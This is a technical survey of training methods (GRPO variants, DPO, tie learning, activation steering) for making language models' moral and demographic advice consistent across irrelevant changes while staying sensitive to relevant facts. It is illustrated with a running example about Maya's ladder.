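Comparing the wording of two written answers about Maya's ladder doesn't reliably show whether they agree. "Maya should have told him about the rung" and "Keeping quiet was wrong, because he may climb that ladder next" share almost no words but give the same judgment. "Keeping quiet was wrong" and "Keeping quiet was not wrong" give opposite judgments even though they differ by only one word. Training for written advice therefore has to compare what the answers recommend, or at least how good they are, not just their tokens.

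It is easy to choose a measure of consistency that misses differences in meaning. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small Llama model on questions about jobs and investments that came in a male and a female version. They rewarded it when its two answers had similar Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. The average entropy gap on investment questions fell from 0.21 to 0.03, although the original gap was not statistically significant. But "Maya wronged her neighbour" and "her neighbour wronged Maya" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy even though they blame different people.

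### Why GRPO never compares the two versions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a form of it that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. The training program then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

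$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how much the model may change. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) used this method to reduce social bias. They point out that it works even when every answer to a prompt is biased, because the least biased one still gets a positive advantage.

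However, the formula never compares two prompts. Suppose the model writes three answers to the clean ladder story, and the reward model gives 3 to "wrong", 2 to an undecided answer and 1 to "not wrong". With the smell added, the scores for "wrong" and "not wrong" swap. The advantages, from highest score to lowest, are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both groups, so training reinforces "wrong" for one version and "not wrong" for the other. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the same problem in models that reason about images, where GRPO standardises rewards within a single view. Reddy and colleagues' reward model doesn't solve it, because it scores each answer by itself, and two answers can each look unbiased but give different advice.

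Demir and colleagues found preferences of this kind in a real reward model, Skywork. They used it to score identical answers under prompts that differed only in race or gender. Skywork scored the answer higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of the race comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. The average difference was about 0.24 points for both.

A constant preference like this doesn't affect GRPO, because it raises every score in a group equally. But the size of the difference also depended on which user the answer was written for. Answers the language model had written for a white user scored 0.331 points higher under the white prompt, while answers written for a black user scored only 0.153 higher. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the prompt that produced the answer. For gender the bonus was about 0.15.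 This bonus does affect GRPO, so training rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race and gender even when the request is the same.

### Four objectives that connect the versions

Demir and colleagues tested four ways to make GRPO compare the two versions of a pair. Response matching, the most direct one, adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between next-token distributions to the ordinary GRPO loss:

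$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \text{JS}(q_t, q'_t)\Big]$$

For each token of a sampled answer $y$, $q_t$ and $q'_t$ are the model's predictions under the two prompts, given the same preceding words. Demir and colleagues point out that this penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

The penalty can also be too weak at the words that decide a moral verdict. Suppose one word in a 300-token answer settles the verdict, and the two prompts make the model certain of opposite words there but give identical predictions everywhere else. The average divergence is then only $0.69/300$, or about 0.002. With the weight of 0.1 that Demir and colleagues used, completely reversing the verdict would add about 0.0002 to the loss.

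Reward symmetrization compares scores instead of wording. A simple program, $\tau$, rewrites each answer for the other version by swapping the demographic words, so that "She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow". The reward model scores the original answer under its own prompt and the rewritten answer under the other prompt, and training uses the average:

$$r_i^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y_i) + r(x', \tau(y_i))\big]$$

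Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts reduces the credit for an answer that scores well only under its own prompt. But it doesn't penalise the gap between the scores, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2, which average 6, beats one with scores of 5 and 5. The method also doesn't use the model's own answer to the other prompt.

Reward expectation matching does use both sets of answers. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the expected rewards of the model's answers to the two prompts, it minimises

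$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues take the gradient of this loss and convert it into a correction. For an answer to the first prompt, the training reward is

$$r_i^{\text{exp}} = A_i - \alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, $\bar{r}'$ is the average for the second prompt, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. Leaving answer $i$ out of the first average keeps its own score from biasing the estimated gap.

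Suppose these averages are 2.0 and 1.4, the answer scores 3.0 and the weight is 0.1. The correction is

$$-0.1 \times (2.0 - 1.4) \times (3.0 - 2.0) = -0.06$$

The answer is better than average, but it loses a little credit because it belongs to the version with the higher rewards. For the second prompt the sign is reversed, so an answer one point above its group's average gains 0.06.

Within each group, the correction is almost proportional to the advantage, so with a small weight it slows learning on the higher-scoring version and speeds it up on the other, but hardly changes which answers training favours. It would not fix the ladder example above, because both groups average 2 and leave no gap to correct.

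Demir and colleagues also identify a flaw in how rewards compare across prompts, which have no common scale. Adding 5 points to the reward for every answer to one prompt would not change the reward model's training loss, so a gap between $\mu$ and $\mu'$ may reflect the prompts rather than the answers.

Transformed reward expectation matching removes this problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt, and then doing the same under the other one:

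$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

If $x$ is the female prompt, the first term compares the scores of the answers given to women with the scores the answers given to men would get if the model had written them for a woman. Any constant the reward model adds for a given prompt cancels out.

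Each answer now has two scores that affect its correction. Suppose the first version's own answers lead by 0.4 points under their prompt, and the second version's lead by 0.3 under theirs. Two answers to the first prompt both score one point above average. After rewriting, one is average under the second prompt and the other is again one point above average. With a weight of 0.1, their corrections are

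$$0.1 \times (-0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0) = -0.04, \qquad 0.1 \times (-0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1) = -0.01$$

so training favours the answer that suits both prompts. This version can also detect the reversed ladder verdicts. Once the model has learned to answer "wrong" to the clean story and "not wrong" to the smelly one, the answers to the smelly story score 1 under the clean prompt, where the clean story's own answers score 3.

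### Results on race and gender

Demir and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, to minimize demographic bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant race and gender pairs, with 16 answers per prompt, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each objective. The pairs were general requests, many about health, and not moral dilemmas.

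The researchers measured bias in forced choices and in written answers. One forced-choice test, DiscrimEval, consists of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Another, Difference Awareness, includes questions on which the model should treat two groups equally. Three language models judged the written answers on four criteria: whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unrequested comments on race or gender.

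Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but more biased. The resulting model had the largest DiscrimEval gap, the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the lowest scores on all four criteria for written answers. In one example, it gave plain guidance on finding a Medicare plan for a white grandmother, but wrote that helping a black grandmother "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support".

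All four objectives produced better written answers than ordinary GRPO, with about the same reward on prompts that mention no demographic group. Transformed reward expectation matching did best. Each method had its own typical failure:

| Method | Typical failure in written answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Stereotypes, different advice and tone, and comments on race or gender, often with dubious citations |
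| Response matching | Short demographic phrases in answers that start out alike and then drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | Different advice, or talk of identity and diversity in only one of the answers |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Mostly unrequested comments or disclaimers, with the advice itself unchanged |

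Answers can differ in substance even when their token distributions nearly match. In one response-matching example, the model was asked about the role of a male or a female change management executive, and its next-token distributions differed by only 0.007 on average, about 1% of the maximum. The answer about the man explained why gender doesn't matter, while the answer about the woman made promoting gender inclusion part of her job. The judges gave the pair 27 points out of 100. After reward symmetrization, the model explained mortgages neutrally to a man but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for women because of their lower incomes and career breaks. Demir and colleagues suspect that such comments score well under both prompts, in which case averaging the scores cannot remove them.

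The initial model was invariant but unhelpful. The objectives slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. Reward expectation matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the initial one. Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 in the transformed method reduced the gap further, but it also lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores.

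The judges' scores can miss inconsistent moral advice because each judge read one answer at a time and had to imagine the other version of the prompt. A judge can catch a stereotype this way, but can't notice that two sensible answers disagree. For example, a judge who reads only "Maya was wrong to keep quiet" can't know that the model excused her in the other version. The three judges gave identical scores on 81.0% of ratings for invariant pairs, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were near the top. Averages over many pairs are more reliable than any single score.

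### Forced choices and written advice

A model can do well on forced-choice tests and still give poor written answers. Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse than the best method on written answers. Even ordinary GRPO reduced the model's bias on BBQ, the test of social bias, while making its written answers worse on every criterion. Developers who train a model to give the same letter for both versions of the ladder story still need to test its written advice.

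Current models show a related gap between the advice they give and the positions they take when forced to choose. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including 50 moral dilemmas adapted from MoralChoice. They first made each model choose a side, then started a fresh conversation and asked it to advise a user who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, the advice of Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B looked almost the same, with no verdict in about 88% of replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy, so political tests are a poor guide to moral advice.

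Pradhan and colleagues' scoring method could be useful for training. Two language models rated each reply from −4 (strongly for one side) to +4 (strongly for the other). Their ratings correlated at 0.98 and were within one point of each other for 97.7% of replies, though nobody has compared them with human ratings.

The researchers then took half the difference between the scores of replies to users with opposite leanings. If advice about Maya scores +3 for a user who thinks she was wrong and −1 for a user who thinks she wasn't, the user's opinion has an influence of 2. A model whose advice ignores that opinion would score 0, but so would a model that never takes a side. A high score indicates a problem only when users ask for advice. When users asked for the strongest argument for one side, the models averaged 3.87 out of 4, as they should, because the requested side was part of the task.

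### Adapting the reward to moral verdicts

The main change for moral verdicts would be to compare the answers' conclusions, because a reward model may score a well-argued condemnation and a well-argued defence equally highly. If it does, even the transformed loss would be zero for a model that condemns Maya in 80% of its answers to the clean story and 20% of its answers to the smelly one.

One remedy, which none of these studies tested, is to keep the ordinary reward for quality but use a stance score $s$ in the matching term:

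$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[s(y')] - \bar{s}_0\big)^2$$

Here $y'$ is an answer to the altered version, and $\bar{s}_0$ is the average stance of the original model's answers to the clean version. This average is a fixed target, as in a consistency loss. Suppose positive scores mean that Maya was wrong, and the averages are 2.4 for the clean version and 0.8 for the altered one. With a weight of 0.1, an altered-version answer that scores 3 gets a correction of $0.1 \times 1.6 \times 2.2 = 0.35$, while one that scores −2 gets $0.1 \times 1.6 \times (-2.8) = -0.45$. Unlike a correction based on quality, this one favours answers whose verdict is closer to the clean average.

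The judge can rate every answer against the clean story, so the two versions share a scale and the answers need no rewriting. Rewriting can introduce errors because $\tau$ swaps every gendered word in an answer. If the altered story makes Maya a man and leaves the neighbour male, $\tau$ would turn the neighbour into a woman. Nor can $\tau$ be used when the altered detail is a smell, which has no counterpart to swap.

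As with the penalties on average scores, equal averages can hide different distributions, so designers should compare the spread of the stance scores too.

### Preferring the model's clean reasoning

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids both the reward model and the repeated sampling. As in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer $y_c$ in each training pair can be what the model wrote without the distractor, and the rejected answer $y_r$ what it wrote with the distractor. The loss for a pair is

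$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x')}\Big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training responds to changes between the two. Both answers follow the altered prompt, so the model learns to prefer its clean reasoning even when the distractor is there.

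The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it is risky to use alone. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the model has become less likely to write either answer. The probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than both.

In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) had models rate teaching quality from classroom transcripts, with a statement about the teacher's experience as the distractor. After DPO training with the model's clean ratings as the preferred answers, both of the larger models gave every transcript the same rating, which made their bias exactly zero but their ratings useless. This collapse is not inevitable, since Irpan and colleagues'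 DPO-trained models kept their accuracy on exam questions.

Nam and Demszky's method, Debiasing-DPO, trains the model to prefer its clean written reasoning over its biased reasoning, and adds an ordinary loss on experts' ratings. The table shows the results for ratings of instructional support on a 7-point scale. Bias is the average difference between ratings given with a favourable statement and those given with an unfavourable one, and agreement is the rank correlation with the experts' ratings.

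| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Nam and Demszky report that the method reduces bias by 84% and improves accuracy by 52% on average. The reduction in bias is similar in all four models. The gain in accuracy comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement started near zero, while the other three improved by only 0.02 or 0.03. The bias measure is a net shift, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

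Training on the experts' ratings alone did not remove the bias, and in Llama-3.1-8B the bias rose from 0.23 to 1.20. The preference for clean reasoning therefore accounts for most of the reduction in bias. But the comparison doesn't include training on clean reasoning without expert ratings, so it is unclear whether the ratings are needed to prevent collapse. This matters for moral dilemmas with no agreed verdict, where designers could replace expert labels with the model's own clean verdict probabilities, such as 80% "wrong" for Maya. That approach is untested.

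Reducing one bias with DPO can also make others worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that disparities on other attributes grew even though the aggregate results improved.

### Ties and biased preferences

A model trained with DPO on human preferences can learn annotators' biases towards irrelevant features. In an experiment in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), every response ended with a signature, and simulated annotators favoured names that suggested a particular group. The original model used favoured and unfavoured names equally often, but after DPO it used favoured names with a probability of 0.96. Adding a parameter for each annotator's bias removed 81% to 95% of this shift. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether all annotators share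 a bias towards a feature or the feature really makes responses better.

Another remedy is to add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature. The training data names each response the winner half the time, which gives an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin, the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss. The loss is lowest when $m = 0$, so a tie trains the model to be indifferent between the two responses. If the model is already indifferent, the tie has no effect.

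Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore use only the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the model favours. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this is the best way to select ties using only the margins. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with two tasks in which irrelevant features predicted the preferred response in training but the other response in the test. In one task, the model had to recommend hotels on price, distance and star rating, and ignore features such as the building's age. With 500 selected ties it was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In the other, it had to prefer safe responses regardless of the number of emojis, and the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

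Both tasks put the irrelevant feature in the responses. Ties would also suit moral advice if, for example, two answers both criticise Maya's silence but only one opens with a compliment to the user. They don't directly help when the irrelevant feature is in the prompt, such as a smell in the story, because both responses in a tie answer the same prompt. Designers could still use the selection rule and train first on the matched pairs whose verdicts shift most. But a morally relevant fact that has leaked into one version of a pair also produces a large shift, so this rule would tend to pick out faulty pairs, and somebody should read the selected ones before training starts.

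## Checking that the model still responds to relevant context

A model that answers "wrong" to every dilemma has a flip rate of zero. Some of Nam and Demszky's DPO runs produced models much like this. Most losses of sensitivity will be harder to spot. A trained model might still judge theft and generosity differently but give the same verdict whether or not Maya's neighbour already knew about the broken rung. Designers can catch such losses only by also testing the model on changes that should alter its verdict.

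### A two-sided test

The test uses two sets of matched pairs. The invariant pairs are used to measure the flip rate. The dependent pairs differ in a morally relevant fact and are used to measure the rate of correct change, which is the share of pairs where the model reaches the right verdict on both versions. Counting every change of verdict would give the model credit for changes in the wrong direction, such as condemning Maya only after learning that her neighbour knew.

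Suppose designers train two models, A and B, from the same starting point, and test them on 200 pairs of each kind.

| Model | Flips on invariant pairs | Correct changes on dependent pairs | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28 (14%) | 176 (88%) | 74 points |
| A | 4 (2%) | 60 (30%) | 28 points |
| B | 16 (8%) | 170 (85%) | 77 points |
| Always answers "wrong" | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |

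Among the models that aren't useless, A has the lowest flip rate, but it has lost about two thirds of its ability to respond to relevant facts. B has kept nearly all of that ability and flips less often than the original. The last column subtracts the flip rate from the rate of correct change. It is zero for a model that never changes its verdict, and also for one that starts with the right verdict and reverses it whenever a story gets longer. Designers should still publish both rates, because a model with 40% correct changes and no flips gets the same difference as one with 90% correct changes and 50% flips. They also need many dependent pairs. With 200, the margin of error on a rate of 85% is about 5 points, so B's loss of 3 points may be chance.

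Some relevant facts should shift a verdict without reversing it. If Maya was rushing to hospital when she returned the ladder, her silence is easier to excuse but perhaps still wrong. For such pairs, the test can check whether the probability of "wrong" falls by more than the noise floor.

The examples with distractors and the examples with relevant facts should also look alike. If every distractor is a long anecdote before the story and every relevant fact is a short sentence within the story, a model can pass by ignoring long anecdotes. Some relevant facts should therefore appear where the distractors usually do, and some pairs that differ in a relevant fact should include a distractor in both versions.

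### Treating groups differently where it matters

A two-sided test already exists for demographic details. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences would do well on 32 of them. Their suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half.

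Four of the benchmarks are about facts. One question asks whether a clothing shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse the cap but not the hijab. The other four benchmarks depend on values. One asks whether it is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair couldn't follow a discussion or to assume the same of a man with a briefcase. The benchmark treats the assumption that matches a stereotype as more harmful. Somebody who rejects that value should leave the benchmark out. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores.

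They report two measures. Let $c$ be the number of questions, out of the $n$ that call for different treatment, on which the model picks the right group. Let $w$ be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

Random answers score about 1/3 on both. CtxtAware can give a high score to a model that rarely changes its judgments. If we apply the same formula to the invented models, A scores 60/64, or 94%, and B scores 170/186, or 91%, even though A misses most of the relevant facts. Demir and colleagues instead used plain accuracy on the equal-treatment questions, which doesn't have this problem.

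Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with more general knowledge did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it less sensitive to real differences. The researchers tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation even changed their answer to neither sex when asked to be fair. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. A general instruction seems to move a model toward treating groups the same or differently, without teaching it when to do which.

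Demir and colleagues tested whether training on labelled pairs teaches a model to tell relevant context from irrelevant context. They mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no demographic group in one run. They applied their cross-version objectives only to the invariant pairs and trained on everything else with the ordinary reward. The same three judge models then scored the written answers to dependent prompts. A judge could give a high mark for using the demographic detail only if it named a specific claim or recommendation that made the answer better than one that ignored the detail. Repeating "as a woman" or changing the pronouns didn't count as using the detail.

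The quality of these answers fell during training with ordinary GRPO, but stayed close to its starting level with either of the two objectives the researchers tried, reward symmetrization and transformed reward expectation matching. Models trained with these objectives used demographic information as much as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and gave better answers to invariant prompts. They also did better on agnostic pairs, whether the judges used the criteria for invariant answers or those for dependent ones. Demir and colleagues conclude that the model seems to learn the boundary between the classes.

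The forced-choice results are less encouraging. On questions from Wang and colleagues' suite that call for different treatment, transformed reward expectation matching ended with lower accuracy than both ordinary GRPO and reward symmetrization. It kept its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions, while the other two methods lost accuracy there. Averaging the two accuracies could hide that the model had become more inclined to treat everyone the same. The gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions grew equally under all three methods. The cause of the lower accuracy on different-treatment questions is unclear. If the matching objective directly suppressed sensitivity, a heavier weight on it should have lowered accuracy more, but the lowest of the three weights gave the worst accuracy.

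### How relevant context moves moral verdicts

For moral dilemmas, the largest test of responses to relevant context is the one by Sauter and Schirmer. They started from 302 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, in each of which exactly one action breaks a moral rule. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations are:

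- Consequences: killing him could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang.
- Emotion: a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- Relationship: the hostages are your own family.

The 22 models, released between 2023 and 2025, ranged from Llama-2-7B-Chat to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the original scenarios, 19 of them usually preferred to follow the rule. Adding the context made nearly all of the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules more strictly without the context shifted about as much as the others. Written reasoning made little difference in the two models tested with it, except that it reduced Qwen3-8B's shift for consequences from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

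These shifts are probably not just a reaction to a longer prompt. Shaw and colleagues found that unrelated stories also moved verdicts on such scenarios, but their figures ignore direction. Sauter and Schirmer report net shifts, nearly all in the same direction, and their relationship variation adds hardly any words. They acknowledge that they did not include irrelevant changes for comparison, so their study tests whether models respond to relevant context but not whether they ignore irrelevant context.

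It also measures only whether verdicts change, not whether they change correctly. The researchers chose the three kinds of context because psychologists have found that they sway people, which doesn't settle whether they should. Further crimes by the gang are a new fact that obviously bears on the decision. The screams may tell the reader nothing new, since the hostages are presumably frightened in the original too. People disagree about whether one may break a rule for one's family but not for strangers. In the terms used for matched pairs, the further crimes are a dependent variation, while the other two variations are arguably agnostic.

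The 132 survey respondents shifted in the same direction as the models, but the relationship variation moved them most, by 12.2 points, followed by emotion at 10.5 and consequences at 8.3. Most of the models reacted most strongly to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer had asked respondents to follow their first intuition, and they suggest that people's quick judgments rely on feeling and loyalty. People who took longer might respond more like the models.

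The models' average shifts obscure cases where they reacted to context much more or much less than people did. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's judgments moderately, but some models completely reversed their choice. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, extra context shifted people's judgments a lot but the models' hardly at all. Across scenarios, the models' shifts had little correlation with people's. Only six of the 66 correlations (22 models and three kinds of context) exceeded 0.45, roughly the level that chance would rarely exceed with 20 scenarios. GPT-5.1's correlations were all about 0.1 or lower.

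### How much sensitivity is desirable?

Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions on what a model should do with such context: decline to judge, follow rules strictly, or weigh the context as people do.

The best argument for declining to answer is that a model's advice reaches many people, who may not notice its influence, as in Krügel and colleagues' experiment. When reasonable people disagree, a refusal leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it. Sauter and Schirmer reject this option because users can get around refusals by rephrasing their questions, and because models that help people make decisions can't avoid moral questions. A model that always declines also gets the same result on the two-sided test as one that always answers "wrong".

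Strict rule-following is most attractive in institutions. Two people who apply for emergency housing in the same circumstances should get the same answer, even if one writes more movingly. A model that follows published rules is predictable and hard to manipulate with vivid details. But it may fail to distinguish a routine breach from an urgently necessary one, such as breaking a window to reach an unconscious child.

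The argument for weighing context as people do is that users mention details because they want the model to consider them. If someone asks whether to report their brother to the police, advice that would apply equally to a stranger misses much of the problem. But it is hard to decide which people the model should imitate. In the survey, 86% of respondents had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35. People may also react to things they shouldn't, such as smells, and a model that faithfully copied human sensitivity would copy those reactions too.

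Anyone who takes this third view therefore still has to choose which human reactions to keep, and they make that choice by how they label the pairs. A strict designer would label the family variation invariant, while a designer who accepts special duties to relatives would label it dependent. Neither would want a smell to change the verdict, and both could run the same two-sided test.

### Steering the model after training

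Sauter and Schirmer also tried to adjust sensitivity without changing the model's weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations while it reads the prompt. They suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

To find these numbers, they ran a model on pairs of scenarios with and without the extra context, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. If $h(x_i)$ is the activation for the original scenario $i$ and $h(x_i^c)$ the activation with the context, the steering vector is

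$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big[h(x_i^c) - h(x_i)\big]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the amount by which the context raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it didn't raise it. At one layer, chosen separately for each kind of context, the program replaces every token's activation $h$ with $h + \alpha s$, then rescales the result to the length of $h$. This should weaken the context's effect when $\alpha$ is negative and strengthen it when $\alpha$ is positive.

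The researchers tested this on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 32 new scenarios and values of $\alpha$ from −5 to 5. They steered the model on the version of each scenario with added context and compared its answers with its unsteered answers to the original. Context about consequences shifted the model's likelihood of breaking the rule by roughly $8.9 + 2.2\alpha$ points, so an $\alpha$ of about −4 cancels the shift on average. For emotional context, the shift was about $2.4 + 2.6\alpha$ points, which reaches zero at −0.9. At −5, reading about somebody's suffering would make the model about 11 points less likely to break the rule, which is a new bias in the opposite direction rather than invariance.

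A more basic problem is that the vectors seem to push the model toward or away from breaking rules in general. When the researchers added the consequences vector to the original scenarios, which had no extra context, the verdicts moved by 2.5 points for each unit of $\alpha$, about as much as they did with the context. Suppose a developer applies an $\alpha$ of −4 to every prompt. By the fitted lines, the version with the context returns to where the original was, but the original drops by about 11 points, so the gap is just as large. The same calculation for emotion and relationships gives the same result. The vectors reduce sensitivity only if the developer can recognise the prompts that contain the context and steers only those.

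Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowers scores by 1 to 3 points on benchmarks of knowledge, language and ethics. Some losses on ETHICS, a set of five tests of moral judgment, were larger. With the emotion vector at −5, accuracy on everyday moral judgments fell from 70.8% to 58.6%. Two of the five tests stayed at about 50%, the score expected from guessing, at every setting, so including them lowers the average loss. At −1, which is enough to cancel the average effect of emotion, accuracy on everyday judgments fell by only 1.4 points.

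A plain instruction in the system prompt was a reasonable alternative to steering. Telling the model to disregard consequences reduced the shift in its judgments more than steering did, although steering worked better for emotion and relationships. Developers can adjust the strength of steering, unlike that of an instruction, but they would need a two-sided test to find a setting that reduces the influence of the smell without reducing the influence of what the neighbour knew.

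### Relevant facts among irrelevant details

Most tests of moral judgment make relevant facts easy to find. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Almost all used scenarios whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts, and only one gave models raw information to sift through. A third tested how models weigh relevant features, and 41% tested consistency.

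In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), six models and a group of ordinary people read short moral scenarios, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and noted what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of these answers without being told to look for any particular verdict. On 12 scenarios from published datasets, every model did at least as well as people on all five tasks. When the study was repeated with 12 new scenarios that contained irrelevant details and less morally loaded language, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting them.

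The differences are moderate. The estimate for Claude, the weakest model, implies that raters would prefer its list of features to the human one about 41% of the time. For each scenario, the researchers also picked the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. The study therefore compares models with careful people rather than average ones. Professional philosophers did no better than the other human participants. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

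No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features matter or in drawing a conclusion. The weakness was in noticing what mattered, a skill that invariance training puts at risk because it rewards a model for discounting parts of the prompt. A demanding dependent pair would therefore place the relevant fact among irrelevant details. The ladder story could include a paragraph about Maya's Saturday errands, the weather and the neighbour's new car, and mention halfway through that the neighbour had pointed out the cracked rung to his wife that morning. In the partner version, he would point out a cracked flowerpot instead, so that both versions are equally long and equally cluttered.

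Designers can also leave out a crucial fact, such as whether the neighbour knew, which a good adviser might ask about. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that test whether models recognise when they need more information. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at this than people, but worse at finding the relevant features.

### When invariance and sensitivity conflict

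Training for invariance can go too far, as research on image classifiers has shown. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined models that earlier researchers had trained to keep their answer when an image of a handwritten digit changes slightly. But a slight change can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered 20 pixels to turn a 3 into what people read as a 5, the models still answered 3. The researchers call this excessive invariance.

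One model was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test images of digits correctly under any change up to a certain size. The proof was sound, but it assumed that no change of that size alters the digit. When Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 images by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human readers on only 12% of them. On computer-generated edits that changed which digit people saw, an ordinary model agreed with the readers 51% of the time, and the robust models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. All of these models classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

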